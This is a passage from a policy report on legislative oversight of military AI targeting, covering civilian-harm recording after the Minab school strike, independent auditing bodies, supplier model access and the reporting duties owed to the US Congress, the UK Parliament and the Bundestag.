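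A Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. American military investigators said that US forces had probably carried out the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by the Lantos hearing in September.

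The role of AI remains unproven. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether the Maven system had helped to identify the school as a target. Cole and Wilkinson cite an allegation that the strike relied on outdated data, and reports that an algorithm picked the target and people failed to catch the error. Satellite images make the allegation about outdated data plausible. According to an Amnesty International analysis described by Military Times, the building stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. An older image would have shown a single military site, although by 2026 the school had its own website.

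But old data could have misled a person as easily as a program. An analyst may have listed the building years ago without AI, or software may have proposed it that week from an old map. Old targets need rechecking in either case, but in the second the software's data also needs correcting. The history of the target list should show who or what added the building and when somebody last checked its use. The missile's own log would not show this, because a Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen for it.

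Homeland Security Newswire reports that the wreckage of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 contained an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and that Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded the drone had been fully autonomous. The missing antenna is fairly good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, although an explosion can destroy an antenna. It does not rule out control through a fibre-optic cable, which some drones in Ukraine use.

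This is much weaker evidence that software chose the victims. Somebody may have entered coordinates before launch, and the drone may have used its cameras only to navigate where satellite signals were jammed. It would then have worked much like a cruise missile, and would not fit the Geneva group's description of an autonomous weapon, which has to select its target. If the drone carried recognition software and a list of target types, it probably would fit that description. Investigators might be able to tell which was the case from the chip's memory, if it survived, and Russia could tell from the mission file.

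A month earlier, a Ukrainian developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, had described the reverse case, in which ten drones lost their communications link and used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. He has a commercial interest in the story, and if the link was down, he may have no record of what the software recognised.

### How well governments record civilian harm

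The assessed result, the last item in the log, depends on people who investigate after an attack. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better, including a shared database of incidents. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reviewed the plan in May and found that the department had mostly completed six or seven of its 11 objectives by February 2025 (the review gives both figures), but had fully met none of them by the end of September 2025.

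The database was due to enter use on 1 October 2025. User tests had found it still unusable, and the Army then stopped paying for it. Only a few commands had held exercises for the teams that assess harm. The Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for an assessment, such as a list of questions that every assessor must answer, so two commands could examine similar strikes and reach different results. It had also not defined how certain an officer must be to call a target "positively identified". The Joint Staff replied that the plan had not required it to, but without a definition, the phrase may mean different things in different commands' logs.

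Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the Department of Defense Inspector General that the department was complying with the law because it had appointed a responsible official and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress requires it to operate, still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan but promised a policy review by the end of 2026. The inspector general answered that the law also requires uniform standards for recording and investigating harm, and warned that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. Just Security says the Pentagon is already violating both that policy and federal law. According to The Intercept (2026), a former head of harm assessments at the center called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

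Cuts reduced the center's staff from 40 people to nine, and those who remain say they are not allowed to investigate incidents such as Minab, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. The law requires the Pentagon's policy to provide a public way to submit casualty reports, but US Southern Command told the monitoring group Airwars that it lacked the infrastructure to deal with them, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. On the day the inspector general's review came out, the commander of the Iran campaign said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. He may have been right, but the department had stopped funding a database that could have helped.

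Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian protection work, and a defence official told reporters that Maven offers a "better layer of protection" for civilians. It might if its data are current, but if the same outdated map supplies both the target list and the check for civilians nearby, the check will repeat the error. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, report that by August 2026 the Pentagon was considering partly restoring the civilian protection programme.

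The Pentagon publishes a yearly total of civilian deaths from U.S. military operations. For 2025 it acknowledged 153, while Airwars counted at least 258, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The Pentagon's assessors made no site visits and interviewed no witnesses. They were still examining 15 incidents, and the total excluded the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

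By early 2019, Britain's Ministry of Defence estimated that its air strikes in Iraq and Syria had killed or injured more than 4,000 fighters. It had acknowledged only one civilian death, from a drone strike in March 2018, and said it had seen no evidence of others. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry's "failure to record civilian harm" as a concern for Britain's plans for AI targeting. In the ministry's defence, its staff could hardly visit towns that Islamic State held, and some allegations against any air force are false. But a camera on an aircraft cannot show who is inside a building, so a ministry that relies mainly on such pictures will see little evidence of civilian deaths whether or not they happened.

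An empty record of civilian harm can be weak evidence that little harm occurred, by the same arithmetic that applies to clean trial runs. Suppose each incident independently has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the ministry's records. Two incidents would then both go unrecorded only one time in a hundred, so an empty record is good evidence that there were hardly any. If the chance is 5 per cent, 58 incidents would still leave the record empty about one time in 20. In either case, a minister could truthfully say that the ministry knows of no civilian harm, so legislators need an estimate of how likely incidents are to be recorded before they can judge how strong that evidence is.

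A parliament can roughly estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two lists. Suppose the ministry records 12 incidents, an independent monitor records 30, and eight appear on both lists. The ministry has found eight of the monitor's 30, or 27 per cent. If it finds other incidents at the same rate, there were about 45 in all. The true number is probably higher if both lists miss the same remote places, and lower if some of the monitor's reports are mistaken. Nobody can make this comparison with the American totals of 153 and 258, because totals do not show which deaths appear on both lists. To make it possible, governments would have to publish the date and place of each incident they accept.

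According to Military Times, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at the Lantos hearing that the Pentagon's annual casualty reports include information on AI involvement, which the law does not specifically require. This information would be most useful if the reports also gave the number of attacks made with and without AI. Ten harmful incidents would be a poor record for 100 AI-assisted attacks but possibly a good one for 10,000.

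## Independent bodies that check the government's evidence

In Britain the Ministry of Defence buys weapons, tests them, reviews whether they are lawful, investigates how its forces used them, and decides which results to show Parliament. Important results can be left out without anybody lying. A team that has spent four years on the example munition may come to see caged lorries as an odd case that the next version will fix, and omit them when it condenses a page of results into a sentence for the minister. The US Army's 2006 request to release new Patriot software had similar gaps.

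Legislators could rely on an outside body to look for such omissions. Before they do, they should ask five questions about it:

- Who appoints its members, and who can remove them or cut their budget?
- Can it see secret results and run the software itself?
- Does it employ people who understand recognition software, statistics and the law?
- Can it stop a weapon from entering service, or at least delay it?
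- Can it report to legislators without the ministry's permission?

A checker who saw only a headline error rate of 0.5 per cent would not learn about the caged lorries. A checker with access to the software could also test it on pictures of armoured ambulances, which the ministry's testers had not done, but would need an engineer to interpret the scores. If the software mistook the ambulances for targets, the checker would need the power to delay the munition until its makers fixed the fault. If the ministry went ahead anyway, someone would have to tell Parliament that a serious fault remained, even if the details stayed secret.

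### The AI Ethics Advisory Panel

In its 2024 reply to the Lords, the UK Government cited the Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which it called "an independent expert panel". Under the terms of reference that the ministry wrote for the panel (Ministry of Defence, 2020), however, the ministry's most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary, chairs it, and members join by invitation only. They advise on principles, policies and frameworks but cannot make decisions. Outside members may not disclose the panel's discussions, and the permanent secretary decides whether an outside member with a conflict of interest can stay.

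The panel first met in March 2021, according to Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023). The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) show that officials expected it to settle into quarterly meetings. That would have meant about 20 meetings by December 2025, but the panel held 11. At two hours each, that is 22 hours in almost five years. If members had divided that time equally among the roughly 250 AI projects the ministry had in 2024, each project would have received about five minutes.

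The panel's well-qualified members have included professors of AI and military ethics, an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, which has often criticised the ministry. But Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023) reports that one member told the Lords committee that a 90-minute discussion "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. She said the panel had so far only received drafts and given feedback. The UK Ministry of Defence recorded that four outside members, including Moyes, declined the May 2024 meeting.

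The Lords committee asked the government to publish the terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes of the Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, with an annual transparency report (paragraph 247). It also asked for the panel to review how the ministry applies its ethical principles in armed conflict and in autonomous weapons (paragraph 248). The UK Government accepted that it had "more to do" and promised to publish the terms, the membership and the minutes of the six meetings held so far, although by the count in *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) the panel had already held a seventh on 25 January 2024. The government replied that the panel's existing terms covered armed conflict and autonomous weapons. That may be true, but members can make little use of permission to discuss a weapon if they never receive its test results. The government was still considering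 whether independent experts could examine sensitive cases.

The Ministry of Defence published the minutes of its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, as promised, but redacted whole passages of some, including those from April 2023 (*MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2023). The panel's web page has its terms of reference, membership and minutes, but no mention of an annual transparency report.

In February 2025 members spent most of a meeting on agentic AI, software that pursues goals with some independence. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025) records a point raised in discussion that current benchmarks are not yet effective for testing a range of performances, and that defence needs its own tests of people and machines working together. This is in tension with the government's claim a year earlier that its testing processes were robust. An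 official also said staff intended to present an analysis of the ministry's Responsible AI Assurance Statements at the next meeting. That would have brought the panel closer to evidence about actual projects, but the minutes of the next meeting record no such presentation.

Members had to wait more than nine months for that meeting, on 3 December 2025. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the chief scientific adviser stood in as chair and that the ministry had not yet decided who would chair the panel in future. Members asked to meet more often, and officials promised a schedule. The panel does not appear to have met since. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that the ministry has replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The new group could be an improvement, but legislators would need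 to know who chairs it and whether it can see a weapon's test results.

The panel therefore cannot serve as a check on paragraph 182. It has the skill to check evidence, but not the independence, access, power or freedom to report. This is not its members' fault, because the ministry set it up to advise on policy. The government credits it with a large part in drafting the ethical principles.

Civilian government already has an AI advisory panel with an outside chair. The Government Digital Service, which helps departments build online services, has a Responsible AI Advisory Panel chaired by the head of a campaign organisation. The panel first met in March 2026 and is still a pilot. It advises individual projects, including teams exploring AI tutors for schools. It can't stop a project, but its chair does not run the department proposing it. The chair also reports publicly on the panel's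 work under her own name, in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026). The panel has found that public bodies often lack sets of correct answers against which to test chatbots.

A panel can be called independent even if a minister chose its members. In March 2026, a member of Parliament asked which experts a defence minister had picked to advise on noise and vibration in the army's Ajax armoured vehicles. Parallel Parliament's *Ajax Vehicles* (2026) reports that the minister declined to name them while the "Independent Expert Panel Review" continued. Keeping the names secret may protect the experts from lobbying, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether one of them used to work for the manufacturer.

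### Bodies with legal powers

Congress created a stronger check in 1983, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, after complaints that the American armed services were too lenient in testing their own weapons. The president appoints the director, and the Senate must confirm the appointment. The director approves the plans for realistic tests of major weapons, monitors the tests, and tells both the defense secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported. Production can go ahead even if the report is unfavourable, so the director can delay a weapon and expose its problems but cannot veto it. A cheap munition's programme might be too small for the rules to apply automatically, though the director can add smaller programmes.

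These powers did not stop Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from ordering a cut in the office's staff to 46 people, about half the previous number, in May 2025. He said some of the work was redundant. The director still had the same legal duties but fewer people to watch tests and question their results. A parliament that creates such an office should therefore control its budget as well as its powers.

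The GAO is more independent of the Pentagon because it works for Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term and has a legal right to see agencies' records. Its October 2026 report covers the Pentagon's wider programme for responsible AI, as well as the gaps the GAO found in ten AI projects. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter stating its duties or how often it should meet.

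The GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing, and the department agreed to both. But officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being restructured. Because the GAO can only make recommendations, it also urged Congress to require the Pentagon to carry out earlier ones on AI, according to UA.News' *GAO*. The GAO examined how officials manage AI but did not run any of their software, so a weapons project could satisfy it on every point and still contain a classifier that mistakes lorries for tanks.

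Britain's National Audit Office has a similar position. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons who has a right to see departments' papers and reports to Parliament. The law does not allow the auditor to question the merits of a policy, so the office could examine whether the ministry's tests of the example munition supported what ministers were told before the purchase, but not whether Britain should own such a weapon. The office would probably need to hire engineers to do this well.

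The military safety regulators have engineers and more direct power. After the Nimrod inquiry, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate the safety of military flying, separately from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. It also covers drones, including those of the ministry's police, according to an answer to Parliament in Beyond the Vote's *The Westminster lens* (2026). But its job is to prevent accidents, and a munition that is safe to fly can still attack the wrong target, such as a bus. The authority also remains part of the ministry.

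The closest British model is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge who oversees how police and intelligence agencies intercept messages and hack devices. For the most intrusive powers, a minister's warrant usually takes effect only after one of the commissioner's judges has approved it. The judge reviews whether the minister had good enough grounds to consider the warrant necessary and proportionate, but does not repeat the investigation. The commissioner's inspectors can demand secret records, and technical experts advise the office.

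| Body | Who appoints its head | Access and skill | Power to stop or delay | Who receives its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics Advisory Panel | The ministry | Policy drafts; experts in AI and ethics | None | The ministry, which publishes edited minutes |
| US operational test office | The president, with the Senate's consent | Test plans and data; test specialists | Full production waits for its report | The defense secretary and Congress |
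| GAO | The president, with the Senate's consent | Agency records; mostly auditors and analysts | None | Congress |
| National Audit Office | The Crown, at the request of the House of Commons | Departments' papers; mostly auditors | None | Parliament |
| Military Aviation Authority | The ministry | Aircraft safety data; aviation specialists | Can restrict flying | Mainly the ministry |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor | Secret surveillance records; judges, inspectors and technical advisers | Can block warrants | The prime minister, who lays a report before Parliament and can remove secret passages |

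None of the four British bodies is responsible for checking whether a weapon's software selects the right targets. A weapons commissioner modelled on surveillance oversight could do this, but would need more engineers, because a judge can assess the written case for tapping a telephone more easily than a classifier's error rate. The commissioner could ask whether the evidence for the example munition reasonably supports the ministry's claims, which is the kind of question the judges ask about warrants.

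### Access to suppliers' models

An independent body with strong legal powers may still be unable to examine software that a company owns. In paragraph 236, the Lords committee called for regular independent AI auditing of the systems that the ministry buys. The UK Government replied that it would "examine options" for contracts that provide for robust inspection and require suppliers to be open about the model, its data and its training. It also said it would consider adding outside experts to its oversight of AI, potentially through an independent body. The ministry does not appear to have published its conclusions.

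The ministry has signed many contracts since, and in January 2026 it named the army's 26 suppliers of targeting software. Their contracts run for four years and mainly serve Asgard, a programme to find and strike targets faster, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The suppliers range from Anduril and Helsing, which specialise in military AI, to Oracle and Deloitte. If these contracts do not give auditors access, an auditor might have to negotiate with 26 companies or wait until the contracts end in 2030.

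Access can mean several things, and some are much easier for a supplier to accept than others.

| What the supplier provides | What an auditor could do with the example munition | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its own test results | Check the arithmetic and the test conditions | Versions that failed and that the supplier did not report |
| A working copy of the software | Run new pictures of ambulances and caged lorries | Faults that the auditor did not think to look for |
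| The weights and training records | Search systematically for paint schemes that defeat the software | Kinds of vehicle missing from the training pictures |
| The training pictures | Count the lorries, buses and ambulances among them | How commanders use the weapon |

Giving the auditor a working copy of the model would probably achieve the most for the least trouble. The auditor could test it on pictures the supplier had never seen, and record its hash to check later that munitions in service run the same model. The supplier would not have to reveal the model's weights or how it trained them. Companies have a fair claim to protect trade secrets, since an auditor may later work for a competitor. For deeper checks, the auditor could work on the supplier's premises and take away only the results, much as Ukraine lets companies train models on its battlefield pictures without copying them.

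The main supplier may not know everything about its own product. Flack's *Blind spot* describes routine cyber tests that reportedly found that cameras intended for the Royal Navy's K3 Scout uncrewed boats were automatically sending signals to an internet address in China. The ministry found no evidence that anyone had obtained its data, and it disconnected the cameras from the internet. Because the fault was in a part made by a third party, a contractual right to see the main contractor's documents might not have revealed it.

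Cole and Wilkinson point out that Britain relies on American technology for much of its military AI and will continue to. A British auditor may therefore need permission from the US government as well as from the supplier, and would be wise to get it before the ministry pays.

Auditors also have to ask soldiers what they think the software does. Drone Wars UK quotes a Bloomberg investigation of the Minab school strike, in which officials said some American personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. People familiar with the contracts said the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. If these anonymous accounts are right, an inspection of the software alone could have found it working as its makers intended. Palantir has reportedly since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence and flags inconsistencies. An auditor could test that feature in a seeded-error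 trial with outdated records.

### Cost, delay and divided responsibility

British ministers have recently reduced the number of independent defence bodies. In a written answer to Parliament, the Ministry of Defence said it had closed one arm's-length body and turned two independent advisory bodies into departmental committees to cut duplication and costs and return oversight of policy to ministers. One of the two gives medical advice on compensation for injured troops, so the change did not concern weapons. But the same reasoning would count against creating a weapons commissioner.

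An auditor can limit the cost by checking a sample of projects. Suppose that 25 of the ministry's 250 AI projects have serious gaps in their evidence. An auditor who examines ten projects chosen at random has about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 25. Examining 27 projects raises the chance to about 95 per cent. The auditor has to draw the sample, since the ministry could leave out weak projects. Weapons that select their own targets are fewer and more dangerous, so the auditor should examine all of them.

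Pay is a harder problem than the number of staff. The Lords committee found that the ministry's salaries for AI specialists were around half what commercial companies offered. An independent body on the same pay scales would struggle to recruit people who could challenge a supplier's engineers. But ten specialists, each with a full cost of £200,000, would cost £2 million a year. According to Drone Wars UK, the ministry has allocated 50 times as much to Taskforce RAID, a unit the government launched in June 2026 to get AI to the armed forces faster.

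The argument for the taskforce is speed, which may well save British lives in a war with an enemy that updates its drones every week. The taskforce reports directly to the head of the armed forces, who said he did not want "another piece of window dressing". The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the unit has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", but does not list them. Some of these controls may just be slow purchasing rules. Ministers cannot exempt a weapon from Article 36, but legislators should ask whether the exemptions cover JSP 936 or the ministry's testing standards.

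Under surveillance law, a minister can issue an urgent warrant without a judge's approval, but a judge must review it within three working days, and the surveillance must stop if the judge refuses to approve it. Similarly, a commander who urgently needed version 5 of the munition's software could use it at once while the checker examined the test results. Three days would be enough to run a standard set of pictures and compare the errors with those of version 4, but not to repeat the flights. Routine updates that passed the automatic tests would not need to wait for the checker.

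The Pentagon's experience also suggests that weak oversight can cause delays. Officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that, while the coordinating council was not meeting, they ran into problems that more collaboration would have helped solve. The blog Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Air Force officials had trouble getting working practices from other parts of the department while building their own governance system. Without a central body, each service may have to solve the same problem separately.

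The objection about command is more serious, because adding an outside checker might make it harder to hold either the checker or the commander to account. The UK Government assigns accountability through the chain of command, the rules of engagement, and named officials who answer for safety. If the checker had approved the example munition and it then hit a bus, each could blame the other, the checker for passing it and the commander for launching it over a road.

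Limiting the checker to verifying the evidence would avoid most of this. The checker might confirm that version 4 wrongly flags about 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles in dry daylight, and that nobody has tested it at night. The commander would still decide whether to launch, and could not claim that the checker had approved a night launch. Internal responsibility is not always clear either. Military Times reports that Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, said at a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon often struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

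A checker with an absolute veto would take a decision about the country's defence away from people whom voters can remove. Britain avoids this problem in public spending. A permanent secretary who thinks a minister's plan would waste public money can ask for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the permanent secretary carries out the plan on the minister's responsibility and sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General. Similarly, a weapons commissioner who found the evidence for the munition inadequate could block its use until the defence secretary ordered it in writing. The ministry could tell Parliament that the minister had given the order, and when, even if the reasons were secret.

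## How the evidence reaches legislators, including secret material

If a defence secretary overruled a weapons commissioner for secret reasons, somebody outside the ministry would still have to judge whether the reasons were good. In paragraph 250, the Lords committee accepted that some material is highly sensitive, but said that there are established ways of handling it and that arguments of secrecy "must not be used to sidestep accountability". The UK Government replied that, where national security prevails, it would share "suitable information" with Parliament "via appropriate mechanisms". It named no mechanism and did not say who decides what is suitable, so a ministry that decided both could keep the promise while giving very little information to a few members.

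### What an enemy could do with the results

There is a strong case for keeping some of this material secret, as the invented test results for version 4 of the example munition show. An enemy who read them would learn that the software mistakes a caged lorry for an armoured vehicle in 35 per cent of passes. Each munition has one warhead, so old lorries in wire cages would use up one munition for about every three passes, on average. The enemy would also learn that false navigation signals leave the munition armed outside its box in about one flight in 13, and would know to deploy more transmitters. If tank crews learned that no flight lasts longer than 30 minutes, they would know how long to stay under cover after hearing the drone. Facts that are harmless on their own can also reveal a weakness when combined. For example, a trial date, the name of a range and a public weather record might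 together reveal that nobody tested the weapon in snow.

This argument is much stronger against publishing the results than against showing them to a few legislators in a locked room, and it weakens with time. Once engineers have fixed the fault with cages and withdrawn version 4, the result is of little use to anyone. An enemy who has been through 300 attacks will also have discovered some of the weaknesses already.

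Defence ministries also struggle to decide what needs protecting. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that a Pentagon memo said outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying material cause "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. A document's secret classification is therefore weak evidence that an enemy could use its contents. It is better to ask what an enemy would gain from each kind of evidence.

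| Evidence | What an enemy could gain | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, and the standard of human control that the ministry applies | Almost nothing | Public |
| A list of systems that identify, select or attack targets, and when a person can last stop each one | Little, unless the programme's existence is secret | Public, with secret programmes in an annex |
| Software version, and dates of trials and legal reviews | Little | Public |
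| Whether the weapon met a pass mark fixed before the trials | Little, if the mark itself stays secret | Public |
| Error rates for each condition, and conditions that nobody tested | Ways to hide from the weapon or deceive it | Annex |
| Recognition threshold, and limits on area and time | When and where to take cover | Annex |
| Operators' catch rates | Little from the average, more from the kinds of error they miss | Average public, details in the annex |
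| Numbers of attacks, aborted attacks and unassessed attacks | The pace of operations, while the fighting lasts | Public after a fixed delay |
| Date and place of harm to civilians | Little, because people there already know where the strike landed | Public |

More than half of the list could be largely public. The pass mark needs a safeguard, because a minister who says that the munition passed a secret test is again asking parliament to take their word for it. The ministry could give the pass mark to an independent checker before the trials, and the checker could then say publicly whether the results met it.

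### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

The American defence committees do not have to rely on a minister's view of what is suitable, because Congress can require reports by law. It passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and three successive acts have each added a reporting duty on autonomous weapons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses, on changes to Directive 3000.09 (DefenseScoop, 2023). The briefing is due within 30 days after a change, according to the text in *Congressional Notification of Changes to Department of Defense Policy*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Congress therefore learns of a change once it is in force. If the Pentagon had issued the revised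 directive on the deadline of 3 September 2026, it could have waited until 3 October to explain it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders a yearly review, but the review would not trigger a briefing if it left the text unchanged.

Congress next asked about the weapons themselves. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Pentagon officials had been "tight-lipped" about which ones had gone through the senior review and what the reviewers had decided. Section 1066 of the act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, requires the defense secretary to submit a report by 31 December each year from 2025 to 2029. The report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that received a waiver, those still under review and those that officials did not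 approve. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

The first report was due at the end of 2025, but nobody appears to have published it or confirmed that it arrived. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, describes the duty to report without mentioning a delivered report. It also notes that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them. The Pentagon may well have delivered the report without its becoming public, because the law does not require anyone to publish even the unclassified part. The public therefore cannot tell whether the four committees received a full report or none at all, although any committee member could say whether it arrived.

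Even a complete report has to give only names and, for approvals and waivers, dates. It need not include error rates, conditions of use or results from operations. Weapons that the Pentagon considers exempt from the senior review need not appear in any of the lists, so the invented government that classified nine of its 12 weapons as exempt would have to list only three. The reporting duty does not cover decision-support software such as Maven.

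Section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to the text in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The same section extended the yearly lists to legal reviews, including any that officials waived. The directive gives nobody the power to waive a legal review, so a waived review on the list would suggest that the Pentagon had broken its own rule.

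Basumallik and colleagues noticed a gap in the duty to report waivers to Congress. Suppose officials grant a six-month waiver in March 2027 and then keep extending it. Congress would receive a notice by April and an entry in that December's report. It might hear nothing more, because each yearly report covers only the period since the last one. The weapon could still be in use in 2029 without a senior review. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a new notice whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on any waiver that has no end date.

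If the committees dislike what they read, Congress can turn the directive's requirements into law, demand further notices or withhold money from particular weapons or uses (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft act with its own rules on human judgment. It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House draft would require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force, but the final text could differ from both drafts.

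The committees also have leverage, because the Pentagon needs Congress to authorise a new Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together its scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials are to confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers by 31 December 2026, the day the second yearly report is due. The committees could reasonably ask for the report before they grant the powers. According to the memo, however, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate.

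A statutory duty to brief legislators also depends on enforcement. Raw Story's *Dem blasts Pentagon during Hegseth hearing* (2026) reports that in May Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, accused the Pentagon of refusing to brief members as the law requires. Reed was talking about military operations in general, and he is a political opponent of the administration. Individual senators have less power than committees and cannot compel an answer. Gallego gave Hegseth two weeks to answer six questions, including whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had its own staff for reducing civilian harm, and no reply appears to be public.

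### What British ministers choose to tell Parliament

Britain has no law that requires regular reports on these weapons, so what Parliament learns depends on who asks and how. Members of both houses can send ministers written questions, and anybody can read the answers. In October 2026 Stuart Anderson, a Conservative MP, asked how Britain was cooperating with other countries to regulate military AI. The answer, published eight days later in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), mentions a United Nations resolution, a series of international conferences and work with NATO, but no weapon or test. The question was also general, so the minister was hardly evading it. A member would learn more by asking which version of a munition's software the lawyers last reviewed, and whether the ministry has changed it since. The minister could still decline to answer on national security grounds, but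 the refusal would be publicly recorded.

Select committees can call outside experts, press witnesses who give vague replies and take evidence in private. They can demand papers but have no practical way to force a minister to hand them over. The House of Commons as a whole can compel ministers to release papers. In December 2018 it found ministers in contempt for withholding legal advice on Brexit, and they published the advice the next day. The government had no majority, and one with a comfortable majority would probably have won the vote.

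The UK Government cited the closed briefings it gave the Lords committee as proof of its openness, but the ministry chose what went into them, and outsiders cannot tell whether they included any error rates. The committee was set up for only one inquiry and dissolved after reporting in December 2023, so it cannot check whether what it heard in private is still true.

The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the British intelligence agencies, is a more durable model. Its nine members come from both houses, and Parliament appoints them from the prime minister's nominations. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013 they can require secret information from the agencies, and they have cleared staff to help them read it. Asterisks in the committee's published reports mark where it has removed secret material, so readers can at least see that something is missing.

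A minister can still refuse to give the committee information, and the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports. The committee normally cannot examine ongoing operations. In 2018 it ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees earlier than it wanted because the prime minister would not let it question the officers involved. Its report on Russia reached Downing Street in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after an election and a long delay in appointing a new committee. The committee's remit does not cover weapons, but Parliament could give similar powers to another body.

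### A German vote before the contract

For decades the German government has had to put every defence purchase above €25 million to a vote in the Bundestag's budget committee before signing the contract. Members can read classified papers in a secure room, and they can refuse or delay the money. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then in the governing coalition, would not support arming the drones that the German air force leased from Israel. The committee did not approve the weapons until April 2022.

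That gives German legislators power when a ministry most wants something from them, but the power depends on the contract's price. At a hypothetical €40,000 each, the army could buy 600 of the example munitions for €24 million without a vote. The committee also would not vote on a software update that cost a few thousand euros, even if it tripled the errors on lorries. When the committee does vote, the rule does not require the ministry to provide test results, so the committee could approve a contract on the strength of a sales brochure.

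The Bundestag also votes on sending armed forces abroad. A 2005 law requires the government's request to state the mission's area, duration and cost, the maximum number of troops and their capabilities. Members can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and they can withdraw their consent later. In an emergency, the government may deploy forces before asking for consent. The law does not mention autonomous weapons, though a member could reasonably ask whether "capabilities" includes them.

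| Route | When legislators learn | Who sees the material | Technical advice | If they are dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US notice of a changed directive or a waiver | Up to 30 days afterwards | Defence committees of Congress | Cleared committee staff | Hearings, new laws, limits on money |
| US yearly report | Every December, possibly after first use | The same committees, and the public if somebody releases the open part | Cleared committee staff | The same |
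| UK written answer | When a member asks | Everyone | Anyone, but only on public facts | Ask again or seek a debate |
| UK select committee with closed briefings | When it holds an inquiry and the ministry agrees | Its members | Specialist advisers, if the ministry admits them | A critical report, or a vote of the whole House |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | During an inquiry, usually after the event | Nine members | Cleared staff | A report, minus what the prime minister removes |
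| Bundestag budget committee | Before a large contract | Its members, with secret papers in a secure room | Cleared staff and federal auditors | Refuse or delay the money |
| Bundestag vote on deployment | Before deployment, except in emergencies | All members | Parliamentary staff | Reject the mission or withdraw consent |

None of these routes guarantees that legislators see a weapon's test results before the weapon is first used. The American operational test reports come closest, but they cover only major weapons.

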